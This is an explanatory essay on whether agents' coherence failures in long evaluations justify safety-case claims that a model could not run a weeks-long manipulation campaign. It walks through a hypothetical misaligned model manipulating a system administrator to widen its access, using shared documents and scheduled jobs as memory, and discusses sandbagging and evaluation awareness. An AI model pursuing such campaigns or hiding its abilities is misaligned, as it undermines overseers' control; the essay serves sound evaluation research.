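# Long-horizon coherence failures in AI evaluations: real limits or weak elicitation?

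## What a failed long run is supposed to show

An AI agent consists of a language model and software, called the harness or scaffold, that carries out the actions the model chooses, returns the results and asks for the next action. The harness includes the control loop, the tools, any memory, and the rules for retrying after an error. Evaluators give agents tasks of hundreds of steps or more and check whether they stay coherent, meaning that their actions remain consistent with one goal, one plan and their earlier commitments. Agents often lose coherence during these tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes the usual symptoms: an agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts away from its goal.

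Some safety arguments treat these failures as good news. A manipulation campaign is a goal-directed attempt to influence one or more people by manipulative means over many conversations, across days or weeks, and it looks like exactly the sort of work that an incoherent agent would botch. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. The model loses coherence in long tests.
2. A manipulation campaign needs coherence over a long period.
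3. So the model could not run such a campaign, even if it tried.

The argument starts with what happened in some test runs and ends with a claim about what a model can do under any realistic conditions. It has to assume that the failure came from the model and not from the way the evaluators ran it, but people seldom write this assumption down.

### Inability arguments

The reasoning belongs inside a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a particular AI system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. One kind of argument a safety case can use is the inability argument, in which a developer claims that the system could not cause a given harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketched an early safety case of this type in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, though they did not claim that such a case would be sound. *Towards evaluations-based safety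 cases for AI scheming* (2024) adds that the claim has to hold without any human effort to stop the system, and reports that developers at the time relied primarily on inability arguments to rule out catastrophic harm.

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave the argument its standard structure. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out how users or AI systems could cause unacceptable outcomes if nothing restricted them. It then designs proxy tasks that are easier to test than the real harm, and that any system able to carry out those strategies could also do. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on them. The argument also needs three premises: fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability in question, the system will stay incapable throughout the deployment period, and the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies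 as the users and AI systems are. Concluding from a derailed long run alone that a system could not manipulate anyone for weeks skips most of these steps.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) applied the scheme to manipulation. Dassanayake and colleagues are concerned with a misaligned model that manipulates employees of the AI company using it internally. They distinguish a direct and an indirect form of the argument.

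In the direct form, evaluators place the model in scenarios close to its deployment, give it an incentive to manipulate, and measure how often it succeeds. The claim of inability holds if the success rate stays below a threshold they set beforehand. Realistic tests need human participants, and a human baseline helps evaluators interpret the result. The model must also attempt the task. Developers usually train their products not to manipulate, so a released model may fail only because it refuses. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore propose using a version trained only to follow instructions, further training, or jailbreak prompts. They noted in July 2025 that nobody had yet tested a model's use of manipulation towards a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight. Google DeepMind (2026) does directly test its models, including Gemini 3 Pro, for harmful manipulation, but it tests for a related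 risk, misuse by people.

In the indirect form, which involves no manipulation, evaluators show that the model lacks some ability that an attack needs to succeed. Dassanayake and colleagues offer three candidates: situational awareness (understanding the context in which it operates), theory of mind (attributing beliefs and desires to others and predicting what they will do) and strategic planning. Coherence is part of strategic planning, which they define as forming a plan of attack, adapting it when something unexpected happens, and pursuing it across separate instances and interactions that share no state. A derailed long run fits well with the evidence they would accept that a model cannot plan, which includes a poor match between its plans and its actions and a failure to maintain strategies over extended interactions.

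They consider the indirect form weaker because it depends on the list of necessary abilities covering every route to success. A model that reads people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone within a single conversation. They also want the pass marks to leave a margin for later improvements in tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning.

Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that current models "probably lack the capability for sustained real-world manipulation campaigns". They made this judgement in passing and did not base it on a test of such a campaign.

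### The inference in use

The best-documented use of this reasoning concerns sabotage rather than manipulation. In a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) observed that the model often made clear errors on agentic tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous action. It did so even in software engineering on small codebases, where Anthropic had tried hardest to elicit the model's abilities. Anthropic concluded that this "casts doubt on its ability to execute many-step plans" of the kind required by many of the company's threat scenarios.

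*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, agrees with the claim about unreliability and the overall verdict of low risk, but questions how strongly the evidence supports that claim. The published tests did not include very expensive scaffolds, such as sampling the model 1,000 times and taking a vote, and METR thought it plausible that such a scaffold would make Opus 4 reliable on many hour-long software tasks. METR still accepted the verdict because these scaffolds would be costly and impractical, and because reliability over an hour would fall far short of what sabotage requires. The failures therefore gave the verdict some support, but much of its support came from the gap between the measured ability and the dangerous one, and that gap has been shrinking. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos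 Preview, Anthropic wrote that it generally no longer relies on capability limits in assessing these risks, apart from limits to covert action and reliability.

### What a campaign of several weeks demands

Suppose an agent sets out to get a system administrator to widen its access rights over five weeks. It would need:

- facts about the target, such as what he has said, what worries him and whom he trusts, still available in week five;
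- a stable persona, with the same tone and the same account of itself, since a contradiction could give the attempt away;
- a plan that puts the steps in a workable order;
- timing, which includes doing nothing for four days and then writing on the fifth;
- recovery when he refuses, or when a colleague of his starts asking questions.

The items on this list do not all test the same thing. Planning and recovery depend heavily on the model's reasoning. Timing depends partly on the harness, because a language model does nothing between calls and a scheduler has to start it again. The facts and much of the persona depend on whether the system stored the earlier conversations and returned the right parts to the model.

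Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that the literature on long tasks tends to conflate. *Horizon*, a property of the task, is the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. *Context length*, a property of the model and the software that serves it, is how many tokens of text the model can attend to at once. *Long-term memory*, a property of the whole system, is whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one. Each can vary independently of the others. For example, a harness can help a model with a short context complete a long task by summarising earlier steps, though the summaries may omit important information. A system with a very large context window still has no meaningful long-term memory if every session starts blank.

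The five-week campaign shows that a task can require persistence between sessions while putting little strain on context management. Two messages a day of 200 words each make 14,000 words, which fits easily into the context window of a current frontier model. But if the harness opens each conversation with an empty context, the agent has lost track of the campaign by the second message. A benchmark that runs an agent through millions of tokens without a break strains context management far more than this campaign would, and it may not test persistence between sessions at all.

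Chen and colleagues also link typical faults to where the system stores its history. When the whole history is in one context, the model may attend poorly to parts of it. When the task outgrows the context, information gets lost when the harness compresses it or hands it over. When the history persists across separate sessions, old entries go stale or interfere with newer ones. A campaign lasting weeks would mostly have faults of the last two kinds, which involve the harness as well as the model.

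### Four explanations of one failure

For example, on day nine the agent asks the administrator a question that he answered on day two, and he becomes suspicious. Four quite different explanations of this mistake fit the transcript.

The failure may reflect **a limit of the model**. In this case, the answer from day two was in the context and the instructions were clear, but the model still didn't use the answer. If this happens under every reasonable harness and prompt, it supports the conclusion that the model is unable to do the task. The other three accounts don't support that conclusion.

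A long run may fail because a weak harness or missing memory kept the model from seeing the information it needed. A summary may have left it out, or the agent may have had no memory tool, which is a store outside the context window that it can write to and read from in later sessions. According to Chen and colleagues, the harness is often the limiting factor in how long a task an agent can finish, and the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better one. They add that a more elaborate harness can also make results worse. They consider separating the model's contribution to long-horizon ability from the harness's to be the most consequential open measurement problem in the field.

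For the February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff. None thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and staff named managing week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity as a persistent gap. The gap may be a limit of the model, but a standard setup can also greatly understate what a model can do. On one test, which asked the model to make low-level code run faster, a novel scaffold produced a 427-fold speedup, more than double the result under the standard setup. Anthropic took this as a sign that some ability was held back by "current tooling rather than fundamental model limitations". Optimising code gives quick, exact feedback and dealing with a reluctant administrator does not, so a gain this large may not carry over to work with people.

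A long run can fail because of **poor prompting or too small a budget**. The agent may have a memory tool but no instruction to check its notes before writing. Evaluators may cap the number of steps, or allow one attempt where a determined operator would allow fifty. METR's point about voting over 1,000 samples partly belongs here, since it concerns money as much as design. An open refusal also belongs here if the evaluators never prepared the model for the task.

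**Sandbagging** is deliberate underperformance. The model could have used the answer but did not, because poor results were to its advantage. Dassanayake and colleagues consider this a particular problem for tests of manipulation, since deceiving evaluators about one's abilities is itself a form of manipulation. They list some tests for sandbagging but say that reliable assurance against it needs more research.

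Anthropic gave three reasons why it thought Opus 4 was very unlikely to be sandbagging. The company had trained the model hard for reliability, poor reliability reduced the model's use and access, and the model's weakness fit a gradual trend across earlier models. METR disputed the first two. If the training focused on short tasks, it might not make sandbagging on long ones much harder, and a misaligned model could benefit from hiding its abilities until a better opportunity came. The trend argument seems the strongest, though it is weaker when a new model differs sharply from earlier ones.

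The accounts can also combine, as when a model with mediocre recall works in a harness that compresses context badly. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, and the elicitation gap is the difference between measured performance and what feasible elicitation would reach. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that until evaluators have some estimate of that gap, a statement about what a model can do is really about a testing configuration.

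### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

Philosophers distinguish competence, which is having an ability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports one account on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A success is therefore direct evidence of ability, but a system can also fail at something it is able to do because something else got in the way.

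Probability makes the difference plain. The question to ask of any test result, as Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, frame it, is whether the result would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. Let the claim be that the model cannot run a campaign. After a failed run,

odds of "cannot" after the test = odds before × P(failure | cannot) ÷ P(failure | can).

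An incapable model almost always fails, so the strength of the evidence from a failure depends mainly on how often a capable model would fail in the same setup. If a capable model would fail 80% of the time with a harness that keeps no memory from one day to the next, a failure multiplies the odds that the model is incapable by only about 1.25. If careful elicitation lowers that rate to 5%, the same failure multiplies the odds by about 20. (Both percentages are invented for illustration.) Repeating the run fifty times with the memoryless harness rules out bad luck but otherwise adds little, because every run has the same defect.

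A success has no such weakness, because an incapable model should almost never succeed. Evaluators still have to rule out a lenient grader, a lucky run or human help. One success shows only that the model can sometimes do the task, not how often, and the success rate may matter a good deal to an attacker who needs secrecy for five weeks.

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) extends this asymmetry by proving that an evaluator who sees only behaviour cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. He concludes that we can't argue from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability unless we assume the model is cooperating. The formal result covers only which inputs a system can tell apart, and it excludes any state carried over from one test to the next. Long runs depend on such state, so the theorem applies to them only loosely. The more modest practical lesson is that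 better harnesses and prompts address two of the rival explanations but may not address sandbagging.

Negative results are still useful evidence. They count for more as other explanations become less likely, but they only support claims close to what the evaluators tested. Both conditions mattered when Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, which argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They also could not establish whether "the model" in the safety case meant the language model alone or included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. If staff will use the model with long-term memory, its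 failure in a test without memory adds almost no support to the safety claim.

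## Whose efforts the test has to match

How much memory, how many tools and how much human help a test should include depends on whose performance it is meant to put an upper limit on. A lone fraudster, a state propaganda office and a misaligned model inside an AI company could all use the same language model for a five-week campaign, and each would get a different performance out of it. An evaluator can judge whether a test used enough elicitation only after specifying which actor the test is about.

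### The four steps of a capability evaluation

The most useful account of this problem is Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from a nonprofit that studies risks from misaligned AI. It defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach, on some measure of risk, in a particular deployment. For the five-week campaign against a system administrator, its four steps might look like this:

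1. Specify a risk metric, such as the number of employees per month who widen the model's access rights because it manipulated them.
2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it. Volunteers might play administrators and exchange messages with the model for five weeks.
3. Elicit capabilities, which means looking for the best performance the model can reach on the proxy task and on similar ones.
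4. Extrapolate from the proxy results to a bound on the original metric.

In Redwood Research's own example, researchers gave an untrusted model programming problems, and the model tried to insert backdoors in its solutions despite monitoring. A red team prompted it to carry out promising attacks. The researchers then used statistics and game theory to conservatively estimate how many backdoors it might insert in a real deployment.

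Complaints about weak elicitation usually concern the third step, but evaluators can also misread a derailed long run at the fourth. They may have found the model's best performance on a proxy task that differs from the deployment in an important way, such as memory, and better prompting on the same task won't fix that mismatch.

### Two kinds of elicitation

Evaluators use much the same elicitation techniques (prompting, scaffolding, fine-tuning) for two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying or interacting with the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on the harm a model might do if something in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the tests.

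In both cases, the evaluator replaces the untrusted person or model with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous, which Redwood Research calls a bounding adversary. The stand-in for a person is a red team, and the stand-in for a model is a version that behaves as badly as the untrusted one might. For example, the evaluator could take a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones, and tell it to manipulate its users. Whether the stand-in does its best is a separate problem, which involves fine-tuning and checks for sandbagging.

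In Redwood Research's view, a red team should be judged by how its labour and skill compare with those of the attackers it represents. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse a model, and each member is probably more skilled. The comparison is harder for manipulation. An experienced fraudster may know more about winning a stranger's trust than a team of machine-learning engineers, but the engineers will build a better memory system. A red team with only one of these skills can't establish the most that an adversary with both could achieve. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, accordingly asks for evaluation teams that combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question.

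The Commission's rules on elicitation roughly cover both purposes. Developers who sign must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors, and must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tool access. The second duty is narrower than generalization-bounding elicitation, since a test can copy the deployed tools exactly and still fail to trigger behaviour that deployment would. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' reported practice with these rules, mentions flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and five attempts per question in some weapons evaluations. These measures change how much compute a model may use, but they would not help an agent remember what it did days earlier.

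The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a fairly demanding standard. Tests should approximate everything that the human adversary in the threat model could extract, using the model's most capable settings, a variant that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. They should also match the adversary's access to the model, so evaluators should fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to release its weights. The standard may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is preparing another version.

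The framework doesn't cover persuasion, so it doesn't apply this standard there. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, does cover harmful manipulation, but it calls the company's approach exploratory and suggests that monitoring after release may address the risk better than evaluations before release. Monitoring may well catch an influence operation, but it can't show that the model was unable to run one.

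### When a person runs the campaign

A human operator can supply much of the coherence that the model lacks. If the model drafts a message on day nine asking the administrator something he answered on day two, the operator can delete the question before sending the message. The operator can also keep a file on the target and paste it into the prompt each morning. If the memory system drops something, he can rewrite it, and if the agent crashes, he can restart it. He needs the model to write good messages and perhaps to stay coherent for an hour at a time. A long campaign therefore requires sustained coherence from the operation as a whole, but not necessarily from the model.

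The operator is limited by labour. He can easily spend ten minutes a day supervising the model's work on one target, but with 500 targets that adds up to more than 83 hours a day. At that scale he needs staff, or the model has to run mostly unattended. So an evaluator should allow a lot of human correction if the concern is a patient fraudster with three victims, but much less per target if it is a mass operation.

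An operator with more targets can also tolerate a higher failure rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one campaign in a hundred succeeds. An evaluator with 20 participants has about an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an operator with 500 targets can expect five.

METR's point about the cost of sampling a model 1,000 times holds reasonably well for a model acting alone in an ordinary deployment. It is weaker for a well-funded operator, who could pay for 1,000 drafts of the few messages that matter most.

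### When the model acts by itself

A misaligned model inside a company has no accomplice to write its memory system, at least at first. It has only what the deployment supplies, though that can be a lot. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's employees can give internally deployed models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

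Such access can give a model memory even without a memory tool, so an evaluator who switches off only that tool has not tested a model without memory. A model that can read old Slack messages has a record of what the administrator said on day two. It could also leave itself notes in a shared document or code repository and, if its permissions let it schedule jobs, arrange to start again on day five.

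People may also help the model without knowing it. Employees restart a stuck session, remind the model what they agreed last week and correct its mistakes, because they want to get their own work done. If the evaluator ends the run at the first mistake, the test will understate what the model could do in an office where colleagues routinely correct it.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe how a campaign of this kind might spread. In their scenario, the model earns credibility through useful safety research, then presents its requests for wider access as a way to speed that research up. It adapts its arguments to each researcher based on past conversations, and gradually acquires an informal network of advocates who believe they are advancing safety. No single conversation has to contain the whole plan, and parallel copies of the model could work on different employees. Whether those copies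 can read each other's notes depends on the deployment, so the evaluator has to find out and reproduce the same conditions in the test.

The two cases call for quite different test conditions:

| Condition | A person runs the campaign | A misaligned model runs it inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The best harness the operator could build or buy, with messaging accounts and a scheduler; fine-tuning if he would have access to it | The messaging, search, code and scheduling tools of the deployed model, with the same permissions, plus any scripts it can write with them |
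| Memory | A purpose-built store with a file on each target, which the red team may repair during the test | Every place where text persists in the deployment, including message history and shared documents, with realistic contents at the start |
| Number of targets | As many as the operator could reach, with freedom to drop unpromising ones | The employees who would normally deal with the model, in their usual roles, and as many parallel copies as the company runs |
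| Calendar time | The full campaign, plus time to build the harness and learn from failed attempts | The full campaign, including the quiet days, and enough ordinary work beforehand for trust to develop |
| Human help | Editing, correction and restarts, within the hours the operator could spare for each target | No knowing accomplice, but the usual restarts, reminders and corrections from employees |

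Calendar time is probably the hardest of these to grant. The European Commission suggests at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations, including design, debugging and analysis. A five-week campaign run in real time would exceed that minimum by itself. An evaluator can shorten the test by telling the model that four days have passed. This may be adequate for testing whether the model keeps to a plan, but a volunteer won't forget anything, grow fonder of the model or talk to a suspicious colleague during simulated days.

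### Why the bound needs a fixed deployment

Each entry in the table describes a deployment at one moment. Redwood Research restricts its account to stationary deployments, in which the models and their environment stay fixed, because a developer probably can't find a bounding adversary for everything the whole machine-learning research community will invent. For deployments that change, it recommends forecasting improvements and rerunning the evaluation as scaffolds and training methods advance, treating each period as a fixed deployment. This works while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond, but not after the developer releases the weights, because it can't take them back.

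OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on the capabilities that may emerge in real use. A good test can still set an upper bound on what a given adversary can get from today's product, even if it underestimates what people will get from the same model after another year of work on scaffolds. OpenAI also recognises that a developer can make its own earlier capabilities report inapplicable by enabling fine-tuning, releasing weights or adding significant new features. For a campaign of several weeks, memory that persists between conversations would surely count as a significant feature.

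In a long campaign, it's harder to assume that the deployment is fixed, even when nobody changes the software, because the assistant's memory fills up. An assistant that has worked with the administrator for six months may already have stored his habits, worries and friendships before any campaign begins. A test that starts with an empty memory leaves out this advantage, along with the stale and conflicting entries that Chen and colleagues describe. It's hard to predict whether a full memory would help or hinder the model, so the evaluator has to test it with one.

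### A negative result about the wrong system

In a hypothetical test, a model starts every session with a blank context, and thirty volunteers play administrators who can widen its access. By the second week, the model has contradicted itself with all of them, and none has widened its access. The evaluator reports no successes in 30 attempts. The company then deploys the model with a memory tool and access to Slack.

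The result may be accurate, but it concerns a system the company isn't using. In the test, the administrator's answer from day two had disappeared by day three, whereas in the office the model can look it up. The deployed system may well be able to run a campaign that the tested one can't.

The blank-session test can still support a narrower claim about a product that starts every session blank. In its list of safeguards against a misaligned model, OpenAI separates the claim that a model lacks autonomous capability from the claim that the system's architecture prevents harm, because the model lacks output channels or can't persist for long enough. The blank-session test supports the architectural claim. This may be a sound reason to release the product, but it stops applying when someone switches memory on.

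This mismatch can easily arise because evaluators have good reasons to give a model less access than employees will give it. eWeek reports that OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions in its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and models gain broader access after deployment. A realistic copy of the workplace, with simulated messaging and a well-stocked memory, would let evaluators close much of the gap without putting outsiders at risk.

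Where an exact match isn't possible, testing with too much memory is safer than testing with too little. A model that fails with better memory than the product has will usually fail with the product's memory too, though not always, because a more elaborate harness sometimes makes results worse. The European Commission takes a similar approach, requiring its signatories to match the integrations they plan or are considering for a model. They must also match integrations already in use for similar models, if they know of them and can't rule out a similar use of their own. A developer whose competitors sell assistants with long-term memory may therefore have to test with such memory before its own product has any.

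## What long-running evaluations have found

Most of the evidence that agents lose coherence comes from simulated shops, puzzle worlds and software tasks. Some evaluators run many models in one harness, some run the same models in two harnesses, and some keep the model and harness fixed but lengthen the task. The comparison a test allows strongly affects how much of a failure evaluators can attribute to the model.

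### Why the first vending agents broke down

The best-known stories of derailed agents come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a test that the company Andon Labs released in February 2025. Its scores are out of date because newer models have long since replaced the ones it tested. The test put an agent in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent started with $500, paid $2 a day for the location, and had to find suppliers, order by email, restock the machine and set prices. Each of these jobs is easy, but it is difficult to keep doing them all for months, over as many as 2,000 messages and about 25 million tokens a run.

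The harness was fairly simple. It gave the model the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history and read and write access to a scratchpad, a key-value store and a searchable database. A second agent did the physical work, such as moving stock into the machine, and GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a mean final net worth of $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task spent five hours on it and reached $844. But every model had runs that derailed, and Sonnet made a profit in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in at least one.

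The breakdowns usually began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent acted as if the goods had arrived, although they might come later that day. It tried to restock the machine and got an error. A person would probably have waited or checked again. In Sonnet's shortest run, the model instead announced that it was closing the business, reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to continue. In o3-mini's worst run, the model started typing its tool calls as ordinary text and never went back to calling tools properly, which wasted about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run recovered after hundreds of useless messages, when the model noticed the date on an old email.

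Andon's delivery rule helped trigger these failures, and stating the hour of delivery might have prevented many of them. The environment is harder to blame for the agent's failure to recover, since the agent could have checked its inventory at any time.

Backlund and Petersson also checked whether agents broke down because their context had filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token window filled. The correlation was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling 86 days before its window did. They concluded that growing input length couldn't be the whole explanation.

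The correlation is weak evidence about memory, though. With only nine averages, the 95% confidence interval around 0.167 runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. Once the context window is full, every new message also pushes an old one out of view, so a breakdown weeks later could easily result from something the harness had dropped. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their window had filled. The timing is therefore evidence against the idea that ever longer input confused the models, but it does little to rule out lost memory as the cause.

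Backlund and Petersson's comparison of memory lengths is more informative about whether dropped history was the main problem. They gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents that could see more of their history did worse. If dropped history had been the main problem, a longer window should have helped. However, they tested one weak model with only five runs per setting, and the results varied a lot. A stronger model might make better use of the extra history. Sonnet's notes may not have helped much either, because it wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad but never read them back. Backlund and Petersson didn't report trying a prompt that told it to.

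### Newer models in the same test

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* covers a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may overcharge, change the terms or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year. Andon also explained the scoring to the agents more clearly than in the first version and gave them better tools for notes and reminders. Because both the task and the harness changed, comparing scores across the two versions doesn't show how much models have improved, and comparisons within the second version are more reliable.

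It is still an unusually long test. A slide by Andon at the AI Engineer conference (2026) lists 2,000 turns for it and at most 175 for the other benchmarks shown. The latest ranking, from 新智元's Chinese news item *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and Claude Fable 5.2 twelfth. The other scores below come from Andon's leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

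| Model | Developer | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | $9,047 |
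| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $8,018 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $3,887 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

The Grok models are the clearest example of what such a list can establish. Grok 4.3 lost nearly all of its $500, while Grok 4.7 made about $10,000. If Andon didn't change the harness, Grok 4.7's result shows that success was possible in it, so something about Grok 4.3 limited its performance there. The cause could have been poor planning, poor bargaining, or even trouble with the format of the tool calls.

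Grok 4.3 might still have succeeded in a better harness. Suppose the newer model rereads its notes every morning without being told to, and Grok 4.3 doesn't. A harness that pasted the notes into each morning's prompt would remove this difference without changing either model. Grok 4.3's failure would then show only that it couldn't keep track of the business unaided. An argument that it lacks the ability has to show that it would fail even with any help its operator might realistically provide. Finding out would require rerunning Grok 4.3 in the better harness.

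A newer model may also score higher without being more coherent, because its developer trained it on similar tasks or because it had seen descriptions of the test. Claude Fable 5.2 evidently had seen them, since 新智元 reports that it recalled from the original paper how the simulator calculates demand. This knowledge seems to have hurt its performance. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed orders too small for bulk discounts, and it paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained poorly. Andon thought that reluctance to take risks explained only part of the poor result. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore do worse than it would in real use, even if it remains coherent and is not trying to underperform.

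Other low scores have little to do with coherence either. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports Andon's explanation that GPT-5.1 did poorly because it trusted its suppliers too much. In one case it paid a supplier that had gone out of business. Andon finds that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices. The remaining differences among the top models may therefore come more from bargaining than from coherence. *AutoVend* (2026), a related benchmark, makes the general point that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

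Chance also affects the results. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that runs vary because a language model writes the suppliers' replies. Opus 5.5 earned about $1,950 less than Opus 5, but Andon's leaderboard gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 alone, so the newer model may not be worse.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best model makes roughly a quarter of that. The estimate is based on a good strategy, not on results from actual people. An agent that stayed coherent throughout could still fall far short by pricing badly.

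### The same models in two harnesses

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the model from the harness. Agents ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, with two chances to act each day, and chose what to sell from 98,843 real products on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. Orders use up cash immediately, but refunds and bad reviews arrive later, so the agent has to connect them to its earlier decisions.

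Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, ran three times in each of two harnesses, for a total of 48 runs. One harness, ReAct, is a minimal control loop with the shop's 26 tools. The other, Hermes, adds code execution, planning, memory and a store of reusable skills. Both have the model summarise its history when it gets long, so a model that writes poor summaries is at a disadvantage in either one.

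Hermes raised the average final net assets by 53.3%, and seven of the eight models did better in it. The exception, Kimi K2.6, did 4.1% worse. Qwen3.7-Max rose from RMB 20,660 and sixth place in ReAct to RMB 59,460 and first place in Hermes. An evaluator who had tried only ReAct's minimal loop would have badly underestimated it. Qwen's gain can be attributed to the harness but not to memory in particular, because Hermes changed several things at once. Qwen's results in Hermes also varied widely, with a standard deviation over three runs of 55.1% of the mean.

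Three people with no e-commerce experience averaged RMB 217,610, and the best agent made 27.3% of that. Six of the 16 model-harness combinations made less than a simple rule-based program that checked the shop daily and filled empty slots from the market report.

This gap between people and agents looks at least as much like a difference in commercial strategy as a difference in coherence. The people's lead came mostly from volume. They took 9,442 orders on average, against at most 3,398 for any agent, with lower profit margins than most agents and about the same store rating. Shi and colleagues also measured how often people and agents did anything during their least active 30 days. People scored 100%. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes scored 22.2%, yet it earned more than GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct, which scored 99.4%. Evidently a shop can do better with long quiet spells than another does with near-constant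 activity.

*RetailBench* (2026), which simulates a supermarket, also found a mixture of faults. Its agents gathered too little evidence, made superficial decisions and lacked a consistent long-term policy. Only the last of these is clearly a failure of coherence.

### Making the task longer

Evaluators have to vary a simulation's length to test whether length causes an agent's failures. A year-long simulation alone can't show this, because the agent might run a shop just as badly for a week.

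*ULTRAHORIZON* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on discovering hidden rules in three invented worlds, and people outperformed them. In one world, the agent moved around a ten-by-ten grid and had to work out what each letter did to its score or energy. In another, it entered sequences of letters and had to infer the five rules that transformed them. The third was a laboratory for breeding an alien organism with three sets of genes. Standard runs averaged more than 35,000 tokens and 60 tool calls, and the heaviest averaged more than 200,000 tokens and 400 calls.

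Luo and colleagues tested whether hard reasoning or length caused the low scores by varying the number of letters in the grid from one to five. As they added letters, scores fell and tool calls rose. The result fits the idea that length lowers scores, but the test doesn't isolate length, because an agent with five rules to discover also has more to reason about.

Luo and colleagues used the transcripts to trace the errors to two causes. One is what they call in-context locking, where an agent gets stuck in a pattern it settled on early. The other is a lack of basic abilities in long-range reasoning, memory use and tool calling. The difference matters for elicitation because a harness might free a stuck agent by restarting it with a fresh context and its notes, but a restart wouldn't give the model reasoning ability it lacks. Luo and colleagues also found that allowing longer runs overloaded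 the context, while another way of scaling up worked better, so some of the trouble came from how they ran the agents. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and the balance between the two causes may have changed since.

Luo and colleagues also found that some agents submitted their answers too early. When the agents could decide when to stop, DeepSeek-V3 cut its tool calls in the genetics laboratory from about 71 to 12 and its score rose slightly, but Qwen3-235b lost 6.44 points in the world of letter sequences. Stopping early hurts an agent only if it would have done something useful with the remaining steps, and an evaluator can check this by making it continue.

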